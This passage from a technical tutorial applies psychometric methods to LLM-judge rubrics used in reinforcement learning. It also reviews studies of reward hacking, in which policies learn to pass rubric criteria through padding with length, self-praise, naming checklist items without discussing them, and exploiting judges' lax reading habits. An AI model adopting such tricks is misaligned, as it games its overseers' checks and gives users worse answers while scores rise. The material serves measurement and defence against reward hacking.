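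$$D = \frac{45}{54} - \frac{18}{54} = 0.83 - 0.33 = 0.50.$$

An index of 0 means that good and bad responses pass equally often, and a negative index means that bad responses pass more often. The standard error here is about 0.08, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.34 to 0.66. The index also depends on how hard the question is to pass. If 190 of the 200 responses pass, $D$ can't exceed 0.19, even if all ten failures are among the worst responses.

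The *item–rest correlation* is the correlation, across all responses, between the verdict on one criterion and the total of the verdicts on the others. Leaving the criterion out of the total matters in a short rubric. If seven criteria are unrelated, each correlates at 0.38 with the total of all seven, as in the earlier example of seven parts, but at zero with the total of the other six.

A correlation can be converted into the slope of a normal curve. Suppose the judge's yes or no comes from a hidden continuous score with variance 1, which correlates at $\rho$ with quality $z$, and the judge answers yes when that score exceeds a threshold $c$. Among responses of quality $z$, the hidden score has mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so

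$$P(\text{pass} \mid z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho z - c}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right) = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}, \quad b = \frac{c}{\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.6 gives $a = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Multiplying by about 1.7 gives the equivalent logistic slope, 1.28.

The formula uses the correlation with the hidden score, which statisticians call the *biserial* correlation. The ordinary correlation with a yes/no verdict is lower. For example, if half the responses pass a question and its biserial correlation is 0.6, the ordinary correlation is 0.48. Using 0.48 in the formula by mistake gives a slope of 0.55. The total of the other verdicts is also a noisy measure of quality, which lowers the estimate further.

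A two-parameter model, once fitted, estimates the slope and difficulty of every criterion together with the quality of each response. The graded response model does the same for a 1–10 rating. If experts have rated every response, a logistic regression of the verdict on the expert rating is simpler and gives the slope and difficulty directly. However, noise in the expert ratings makes the curve look flatter than it is. The regression also works when the reward is a single question and there are no other verdicts to correlate it with.

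### How much data a slope needs

The next table shows 95% intervals for the slope when the estimated correlation is 0.6. They are calculated as if this were an ordinary correlation between two continuous scores from unrelated responses. Real intervals are wider because verdicts are yes or no and several responses share each prompt.

| Responses | Interval for a slope of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 to 1.14 |
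| 200 | 0.58 to 0.93 |
| 500 | 0.64 to 0.86 |

Fifty responses are enough to find a question that doesn't work at all, but not to choose between two decent ones. The usual rule of thumb for questionnaires is a few hundred people to fit a two-parameter model, and 500 or more for a graded one. If several responses share a prompt, a developer can account for this by resampling whole prompts when calculating the interval, as Zhu did with questions.

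How reliably a parameter can be estimated depends on the number of observations behind it. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 models grade students' science answers and estimated each model's ability and each answer's difficulty. When they repeated the analysis on random halves of the answers, the two sets of ability estimates correlated at more than 0.99. When they split the graders instead, leaving only eight or nine per answer, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.79. They didn't estimate discrimination, because it would have added another parameter for every answer.

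A criterion with eight rollouts has the same shortage of data. If the four best rollouts pass and the four worst fail, the best-fitting slope is infinite. A prior prevents this by pulling uncertain estimates towards an ordinary value. Choi and colleagues used one with a median slope of 1 and 95% of its probability between about 0.38 and 2.66. Suppose the slope fitted without the prior is 4. If the standard error of its logarithm is 1, as it might be with very few rollouts, the prior lowers the estimate to about 1.3. If the standard error is 0.25, the estimate falls only to about 3.

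### A question that tracks length

These calculations depend on how the developer ranked the responses. Suppose the 200 responses are equally divided between long and short at every level of quality, and the question asks whether the answer is thorough. Ranked by the judge's own total over the other criteria, the top 54 responses contain 45 passes and the bottom 54 contain 18, so the index is 0.50 as before. Ranking the same responses by expert rating gives a different result:

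| Expert rating | Long responses that pass | Short responses that pass | All that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 54 | 21 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 30 of 54 |
| Middle 92 | 36 of 46 | 15 of 46 | 51 of 92 |
| Bottom 54 | 21 of 27 | 9 of 27 | 30 of 54 |

The index is now zero. It was 0.50 using the judge's total because the judge also favours length on the other criteria, so the long responses ranked highest. A larger bank would only make the wrong figure more precise, and a two-parameter model fitted to the judge's verdicts would have the same problem.

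The table also shows the cause, which is that 78% of long responses pass but 33% of equally good short ones do. Psychologists call this *differential item functioning*, when people from two groups have different chances of passing a question despite being equal on the quality it should measure. Test developers check for it to find, for example, questions that favour boys over equally able girls.

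The standard *Mantel–Haenszel* method combines the comparisons from each quality band into one odds ratio. In band $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of long responses that pass and fail, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers for short responses, and $N_k$ the total. Then

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k} = \frac{7.00 + 12.13 + 7.00}{1.00 + 1.63 + 1.00} = 7.2.$$

An odds ratio of 1 means length makes no difference when quality is equal. The Educational Testing Service, which runs many American exams, treats odds ratios above about 1.9 as large.

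Bias checks on school tests usually match pupils by total score, which is risky with a judge. If most criteria favour length, a long response with a total of five is actually worse than a short response with the same total. Comparing the two hides the bias, so responses should be matched by expert ratings instead.

An odds ratio far from 1 can reflect a real difference between long and short responses as well as an error by the judge. For example, long responses should pass "Shows the steps to 780 mEq" more often than short ones with the same overall rating, because showing steps takes space. Experts' verdicts on the same criterion can show whether the judge is wrong. If the judge passes 30% of the long responses that lack the steps but only 5% of the short responses that lack them, it is biased toward long responses.

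For a single overall rating, a developer can regress the difference between the judge's score and the human score on length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating the requests that language learners write, demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in preference for length. The difference grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation increase in length. The tutorial's earlier reliability and agreement statistics didn't reveal the effect.

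### Prompt variants as items

A developer with one question can create something like a scale by wording the judge's instructions in several ways. Choi and colleagues made three variants of each judge prompt, with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They fitted a graded response model in which each prompt $p$ had its own slope and thresholds, while the quality $\theta_j$ of response $j$ was the same for all of them:

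$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})\big)}$$

They measured how tightly the quality estimates clustered within each score, and how much this tightness varied between prompts. They didn't compare slopes between judges, because a judge that uses only 3, 4 and 5 has fewer thresholds than one that uses the whole scale. For the variation between prompts, they accepted a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of up to 0.10. None of the seven judges met both this limit and the reliability cut-off of 0.7 on every criterion. The coefficient was mostly below 0.20 for ratings of summaries, but ranged from 0.16 to 1.32 for ratings of images.

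Better instructions sometimes reduced variation. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, variation fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a more detailed prompt and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned first. But adding reasoning to the detailed prompt raised variation for GPT-4o mini from 0.21 to 0.47. Reliability on the same question ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 across judges with a three-point scale, and from 0.91 to 0.95 with a five-point scale. A seven-point scale did not consistently improve it further.

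The model counts whatever the four prompts have in common as quality. Because the prompts differ so little, this includes most of the judge's mistakes. The image ratings are a real case of the problem in the length example. Their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their correlations with human ratings were close to zero. The ranking from such a judge is consistent but useless for training. On one image task, the quality estimated from the judges' scores levelled off or even fell as human scores rose.

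### Judges as a facet

The *many-facet Rasch model* adds a term for the judge. It gives the log-odds that judge $j$ awards response $n$ a score of $k$ on item $i$ and not the score just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P(X_{nij}=k)}{P(X_{nij}=k-1)} = z_n - b_i - s_j - t_k$$

Here $X_{nij}$ is the score, $z_n$ the response's quality, $b_i$ the item's difficulty, $s_j$ the judge's severity and $t_k$ the threshold for score $k$. The standard model has no discrimination term, so it can't be used to rank questions by how well they separate responses. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes newer versions that relax this restriction and related assumptions, such as equal consistency among raters. The standard model is still useful for finding questions that a particular judge interprets differently from people.

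In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate 70 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, from disrespect to calls for genocide. More than 200 people had already rated each comment. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, then looked for questions on which a model was stricter or more lenient than its general severity predicted. They found this in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models were more likely than their general severity predicted to answer yes to the overall question of whether the comment was hate speech. They were mostly less likely than predicted to answer yes to the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. The same judge can therefore be biased in opposite directions on an overall question and a list of specific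 ones.

The same study tested a larger set of comments for differential functioning by the group that a comment targeted, and found a significant effect in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. Reversing the order of the questions also made most models less likely to choose a more hateful answer, significantly so for four of them. A developer who puts all the criteria into one judge call should therefore keep them in the same order for every rollout in a group.

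The fitted thresholds can also show that a rating scale has too many points. On the question about violence, the models agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient, was 0.76), but the thresholds were out of order. This suggests that the models didn't use the middle answers as steps between the extremes. The usual remedy is to merge neighbouring answers.

At least part of the sample of responses sent to experts should be random, because sending only those on which several judges disagree could miss cases that people find difficult but judges agree on. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings of 1,600 summaries on four qualities by 17 LLM judges and eight people. It fits separate many-facet models for the people and the judges, then measures how far each group's ratings of each summary on each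 quality differed from its model's predictions. These deviations correlated at only 0.15 between the two groups, though noise must explain part of the weak correlation, since only eight people rated each summary. On factual consistency, 75% of cases counted as hard for the judges and 51% as hard for people, while on coherence the figures were 35% and 57%.

### Predicting parameters from the text

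Prompt-specific criteria rarely have enough rollouts to estimate their difficulty and discrimination well, so Rubric Response Theory also uses data from other criteria. Yazdani and colleagues' *Response Parameter Network* takes embeddings of the prompt and the criterion from a separate text model and predicts the criterion's difficulty and discrimination. It can do this for a criterion that no judge has used yet. After each training step, the method estimates the quality of every rollout from the verdicts on it, holds those estimates fixed, and adjusts the network to make the observed verdicts more probable.

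The network predicts difficulty moderately well. The rank correlation between its predictions and the observed failure rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.48 across four datasets. Updating it during training slightly raised the correlation between its predictions and the next step's pass rates, from 0.58 to 0.60.

The evidence for its predictions of discrimination is much weaker. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rollout's other verdicts. They scored each method by how often it gave a pass a higher probability than a failure, where guessing gives 50%:

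| Prediction method | All criteria together | Within each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other verdicts | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Text only, no other verdicts | 74.1% | 50.0% |
| Other verdicts, predicted difficulty, equal discriminations | 79.4% | 65.8% |
| Other verdicts, predicted difficulty and discrimination | 79.5% | 65.8% |

Predicted discriminations added 0.1 points overall and nothing within criteria. The comparison within criteria is closer to what GRPO does, because it tests whether the method can predict which rollouts will pass a given criterion. On that comparison, the network did no better than a plain average of the other verdicts.

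This makes the 1.7-point training gain over the criterion sum harder to interpret. The variants that set every discrimination to 1 also used cruder difficulties, based on pass rates, so the gain may come mainly from better difficulties. A training run with predicted difficulties and equal discriminations would show whether it does. Even a perfect network would learn only how well a criterion agrees with this judge's other verdicts. Expert ratings of a few thousand responses would be a more useful training target, though expensive to collect.

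### Variation between rollouts as a weight

It takes less work to give more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* with POW3R, which starts from human weights and adjusts them during training. They found that the policy met many of the important criteria either every time or never, so those criteria provided no signal. POW3R beat the ordinary criterion sum in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. DIVA similarly weights graded criterion scores by their variance across responses.

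*RuACT* (2026) gives a simplified formula inspired by POW3R. If a share $p$ of the group passes a criterion, its weight is multiplied by

$$1 + 2p(1-p).$$

The multiplier is 1.5 when half the rollouts pass, 1.18 when 90% pass and 1 when all of them do. It depends only on the pass rate, so it can't distinguish between reasons for passing. Take three criteria that half the rollouts pass:

| Criterion | Multiplier | Discrimination on the judge's other verdicts | Discrimination on expert ratings |
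|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a safe dose, judged correctly | 1.5 | Low if the other criteria cover other qualities | High |
| "Is thorough", which the judge bases on length | 1.5 | High if the other verdicts also favour length | Near zero |
| A vague criterion on which the judge guesses | 1.5 | Near zero | Near zero |

Item response theory would reduce the weight of the guesses, but it could also reduce the weight of the safe dose and increase that of length. Of the three statistics, only discrimination on expert ratings favours the right criterion. The simplified formula limits the harm from a wrong weighting because its multipliers stay between 1 and 1.5, so an essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 always counts for more than an optional one with a weight of 0.3.

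Yazdani and colleagues compared these methods in single training runs of Qwen3.5-4B. The trained policies earned 73.8% of the available rubric points with the criterion sum, 74.7% with POW3R, 73.1% with DIVA and 75.5% with Rubric Response Theory. In their test with errors on 30% of the criteria, Rubric Response Theory's advantages stayed closer to the clean ones than those of either variance-based method on every dataset. This fits the table, because random errors can raise a criterion's variance and therefore its weight.

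### Revising questions and repeating the check

A low discrimination doesn't reveal what is wrong with a question. Zhu recommends calculating every reliability statistic on the correct verdicts as well as the judge's, and the same comparison works for a single criterion. Here both columns measure discrimination against the experts' overall ratings:

| Using the judge's verdicts | Using experts' verdicts | Likely cause |
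|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The judge misapplies the criterion, so reword it or change the judge |
| Low | Low | The criterion covers a minor or separate quality, or nearly all responses get the same verdict |
| High | Low | The judge's general impression decides the verdict |
| High | High | None, so keep the question |

The second row needs care, because it can include an essential safety criterion that almost every response meets. A separate measure of importance helps here. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, use the *content validity ratio*, which is

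$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

when $n_e$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential. Four votes out of five give 0.6 and one gives −0.6. A criterion with a high ratio should stay in the rubric whatever its discrimination. Aich and colleagues used language models in the role of experts, so their own ratios are only as good as those models' judgment.

They also list nine common faults, including subjective wording, several requirements in one criterion, and near-duplicates. To test whether numerical signals could identify a fault, they damaged 60 expert-written rubrics. A simple classifier identified the right fault out of eight in 75.0% of cases, against 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 reading the rubric. But the classifier used the change in these signals from the undamaged version, which a developer wouldn't have. Asking a strong model what is wrong with a question is therefore a reasonable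 start, but reading the responses the judge got wrong is more reliable.

Estimates also go out of date as the policy improves. If a developer sets the average quality of the current rollouts to zero at every checkpoint, a one-unit improvement lowers every question's difficulty by one unit, although the questions haven't changed. Questions that suited the early policy eventually stop separating its rollouts. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. Among its groups with no variation in reward, only 2.2% had every response at 0.2 or below, while 95.5% had every response at 0.8 or above and so needed harder criteria.

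A rising pass rate is more worrying when quality hasn't risen with it. The length test can detect this if we use early and late rollouts as the two groups. Suppose that, among responses with the same expert rating, 40% of the early ones pass and 70% of the late ones do. The odds ratio is 3.5, so the question has become easier to pass without better answers. With 50 responses from each checkpoint, the 30-point difference is about three times its standard error, so the sample is small enough to repeat the check every few hundred steps.

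The judge may have changed instead of the policy. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes, a rater's severity can drift, and the provider of a hosted model can replace it without notice. To check whether the judge has changed, the developer can have the current judge score the early rollouts again. If it gives them the same verdicts as before, the policy has probably learned to pass the question without improving its answers.

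## Whether several questions are harder to exploit than one

When a policy learns to pass a question without giving better answers, it has exploited the question. The usual argument that a rubric makes this harder rests on three premises:

- Each question has its own weaknesses, so a trick that fools the judge on one question does nothing for the others.
- A trick that works on one question earns only that question's share of the reward.
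- Fooling the judge on every question takes so many tricks that writing a better answer is easier.

The bicarbonate rubric shows why several questions might be harder to exploit than one. A policy that calls every blood value "severe" might pass the criterion about reading the base deficit, but that criterion carries 0.3 of a total weight of 5.3, or about 6% of the reward. With a single question, one successful trick could earn the whole reward.

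### A model with two tricks

Suppose a rubric has $K$ equally weighted yes/no criteria, and each rollout passes each criterion independently with probability 0.5. A few rollouts in a large group use a trick that makes one criterion certain to pass, which raises their expected reward by $0.5/K$. A few others add length, which raises their chance of passing each criterion from 0.5 to 0.7 and so raises their expected reward by 0.2, whatever $K$ is.

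GRPO divides these gains by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $0.5/\sqrt{K}$. The expected advantages are therefore

$$\frac{0.5/K}{0.5/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2}{0.5/\sqrt{K}} = 0.4\sqrt{K}.$$

| Criteria | One-criterion trick: reward gain | One-criterion trick: advantage | Added length: reward gain | Added length: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
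| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.26 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

Adding criteria protects against a trick that fools only one of them, although GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the protection weaker than each criterion's share of the total score suggests. It doesn't protect against length. With three or more criteria, length is the better exploit, and its advantage grows with each further criterion because independent differences between rollouts average out but the effect of length doesn't. A real improvement on every criterion would get the same boost, so a longer rubric amplifies whatever its criteria have in common, whether that is quality or a shared weakness. If a halo effect already correlates the verdicts, the advantage from length levels off instead of growing without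 limit.

A trick that fools only one criterion can still have its full effect on training when the reward averages several. Suppose eight rollouts get identical verdicts on nine of ten criteria, and four of the rollouts use a trick to pass the tenth. The two groups' rewards differ by only 0.1, but GRPO's normalization turns them into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if the tenth criterion were the only question.

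### Judge errors that the policy learns to trigger

A training run can show whether real weaknesses belong to single criteria or to the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on summed criterion scores, using 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in training. On the model's responses from before this training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both domains.

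Every 25 steps, the team graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts per domain and looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. Their *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

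The rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to exploit the judge, because some criteria flip from fail to pass between checkpoints by chance, and these make up a larger share of new passes as real improvement slows. The reward curves are stronger evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising, while the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The same policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that score.

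An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted such a large gap. On criteria labelled by medical experts, GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 was 76.3, compared with 80.2 for gpt-oss-120b and 79.7 to 80.9 for the panel members. Yet during training, GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected. The panel members agreed with the experts only about as well as gpt-oss-120b did, so some of the credits that the panel took away from gpt-oss-120b may have been deserved.

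Mahmoud and colleagues then had a language model describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits in general terms and sorted the descriptions. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate all three groups:

| Kind of error | Share | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer shows the steps to 780 mEq and never gives the adjusted dose |
| The judge treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a partial correction without saying why |
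| The judge accepts something related but different | 29.4% | The answer warns about bicarbonate in general, and the judge credits the overcorrection criterion |

The shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges and both domains. These are reading habits that a judge can apply to almost any criterion. Prompt-specific rubrics may even steer the policy towards exploiting these habits. A trick that works only on the criterion "recommends about 150 mEq" won't help on other prompts, so a policy trained on thousands of prompts would mostly learn general tricks.

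The same team found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This *self-internalization gap* should close as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Within each run, the gap's movement correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more, and the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel score's best point. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Even before training, the policy could satisfy most of the medical criteria when they were in its prompt. It scored 0.75, about twice what any checkpoint of the weak-judge run scored without them.

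### Reward models that fail together

Researchers found a similar limit in reward models before rubrics became common. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best, on both the summarization and the dialogue data.

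Combining five reward models cancelled some of these individual errors. Ensembles beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Training still exploited errors that all five models shared. For example, summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

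*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that adding unbiased reward models brings the trained policy closer to the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to the one that their biased average would produce. Similarly, in the correlated-error formula, adding questions cannot reduce the error below a certain level. If an ensemble of five separately pretrained models scoring the same question still shares exploitable errors, one judge's answers to a ten-question rubric probably share more.

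### What a trick pays and what it costs

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known weakness in the reward and watched the policy find it. Their environment, CHERRL, computes

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary rubric score from a judge, $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature, and $\alpha$ is the bonus, normally 0.5. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset, VerInstruct, and on HealthBench. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench.

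Wang and colleagues dated the onset of exploitation to the step where the biased reward had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They compared this step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
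| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense. If a feature tends to accompany good answers, training on quality also reinforces that feature, and the policy soon produces many answers that earn the bonus. Length is probably one such feature, because longer answers often contain more of what a rubric rewards.

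The self-praise bonus also lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks. Training the policy on HealthBench raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus.

Since the bonus is added to the total score, adding criteria would not dilute it, and it behaves like length in the model above. The experiments still provide some evidence about dilution, because runs were repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and exploitation spread at almost the same speed once it had begun. With the fixed format, for example, the feature's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. A smaller bonus may therefore delay the discovery of a trick without slowing its spread much. However, one criterion out of ten would add only 0.1, which is less than any bonus the team tested.

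The fixed format was the only exploit that spread slowly, and it was also the hardest to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained policy produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. Criteria that are hard to fake should therefore protect better than a larger number of easy ones, but many rubric criteria are easy to fake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested edits to answers on 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the criterion sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

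### Predictable questions

High stakes can inflate scores even on school tests with dozens of questions. In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported that average maths scores in a large American school district fell by about half a school year when it switched from one commercial test to another, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave a sample of pupils the old test. These pupils scored about half a year lower than pupils had when teachers were still preparing classes for it. In 1998 Koretz and Barron reported a similar gap in Kentucky. Fourth-grade reading scores on a state test with rewards and sanctions for schools had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while scores on a national test without such stakes had hardly moved.

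A test covers only a sample of a subject. If the test's content and format stay the same from year to year, teachers can prepare pupils for that sample and neglect the rest of the subject. Adding questions doesn't prevent this if the questions are predictable.

Rubric training has the same feature, because the judge applies the same criteria every time a prompt comes up. Shan and Shao describe exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that generic criteria are the most predictable. If "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary is rewarded on all those prompts.

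Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same responses every 20 steps. On the harder part of HealthBench, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score dropped about 22 points from its peak.

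Their remedy makes the test less predictable. At each step they drop a random share of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all rollouts of a prompt so that the comparison stays fair. These are averages for the 8-billion-parameter policy over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: wrongly credited |
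|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

"Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that GPT-4o mini accepts and Claude rejects. Scoring a changing subset of about half the criteria led to less exploitation than scoring all of them every time. On the medical data, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little.

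Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Each condition had only one run. The stronger judge also graded against written criteria, so its scores don't capture faults that the criteria don't mention.

Near-duplicate criteria add little new for the policy to satisfy, and they weaken the protection that comes from randomly dropping criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time, so at most steps at least one still rewards the same shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which further improved the stronger judge's score in both domains and at all three model sizes.

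### Qualities that no question covers

All of this concerns questions that the judge answers wrongly. A policy can also exploit what the questions leave out, even if the judge answers every one correctly.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in pay schemes in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. In their simplest case, the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, and the worker will do a certain amount without a bonus. At a fixed wage, the worker will divide that effort as the employer wishes. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, moves all the effort there, so the best bonus is zero if the unmeasured task is essential. In their best-known example, paying teachers based on test scores may push them to neglect curiosity and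 creative thinking. An AI policy isn't paid a wage, but a developer can weaken its incentive in other ways, such as stopping training early or penalizing movement away from the starting model.

Designers of rewards for AI face the same difficulty as people who write contracts, as *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues, because neither can put everything they want into a form that guides behaviour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove how costly an omission can be. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes that people care about, and the reward depends on only $J < L$ of them. They make these assumptions:

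- True utility $U$ is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
- The possible states satisfy $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and also rises strictly with every attribute. At the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.
- The reward is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute it includes, and the optimizer pushes it as high as it can go.

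Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on one state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed capacity to raise an attribute in the reward, and score higher, so optimization would not have finished.

That outcome need not be terrible, because the lower bound may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which it can be terrible, which is that for every level $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set (closed and bounded). Then for any incomplete reward and any level $u$, full optimization drives utility down to $u$ or lower, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition is also necessary. If it fails, an optimizer can push some incomplete reward to its limit while utility keeps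 returning to an acceptable level.

A variant of their four-attribute example shows how the number of questions matters. Let an answer's accuracy, completeness, relevance and brevity each have a value of at least 0. Utility is their sum, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The untrained policy starts at 6, 3, 6 and 3, for a utility of 18. If the reward is the sum of $J$ attributes, optimization takes each of those to $10/\sqrt{J}$ and the rest to zero, so final utility is $10\sqrt{J}$:

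| Attributes in the reward | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 |

Each added attribute helps, which is a good reason to prefer several questions to one narrow one. But when the reward includes only three of the four attributes, the policy still ends up worse than it started. It may improve before it declines, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

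Real training meets these assumptions only in part. Completeness and brevity compete, but a policy can often become more accurate and more complete at the same time. Developers also stop long before the reward reaches its limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from the optimizer if they revise the reward as the state changes. For a rubric, that means adding criteria as new faults appear.

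### Better rubric scores and worse answers

The gap between a training reward and the quality it should measure has two parts:

$$R_{\text{judge}} - Q = (R_{\text{judge}} - R_{\text{panel}}) + (R_{\text{panel}} - Q)$$

$R_{\text{judge}}$ and $R_{\text{panel}}$ are the rubric scores from the training judge and the reference panel, and $Q$ is true quality on the same scale. The first bracket is judge error, which a stronger judge can reduce. The second is mostly rubric omission, which a stronger judge can't fix because it would apply the same incomplete rubric.

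Mahmoud and colleagues measured the omission by taking the medical policy trained with the strong judge and asking their panel to compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric in view, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

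| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
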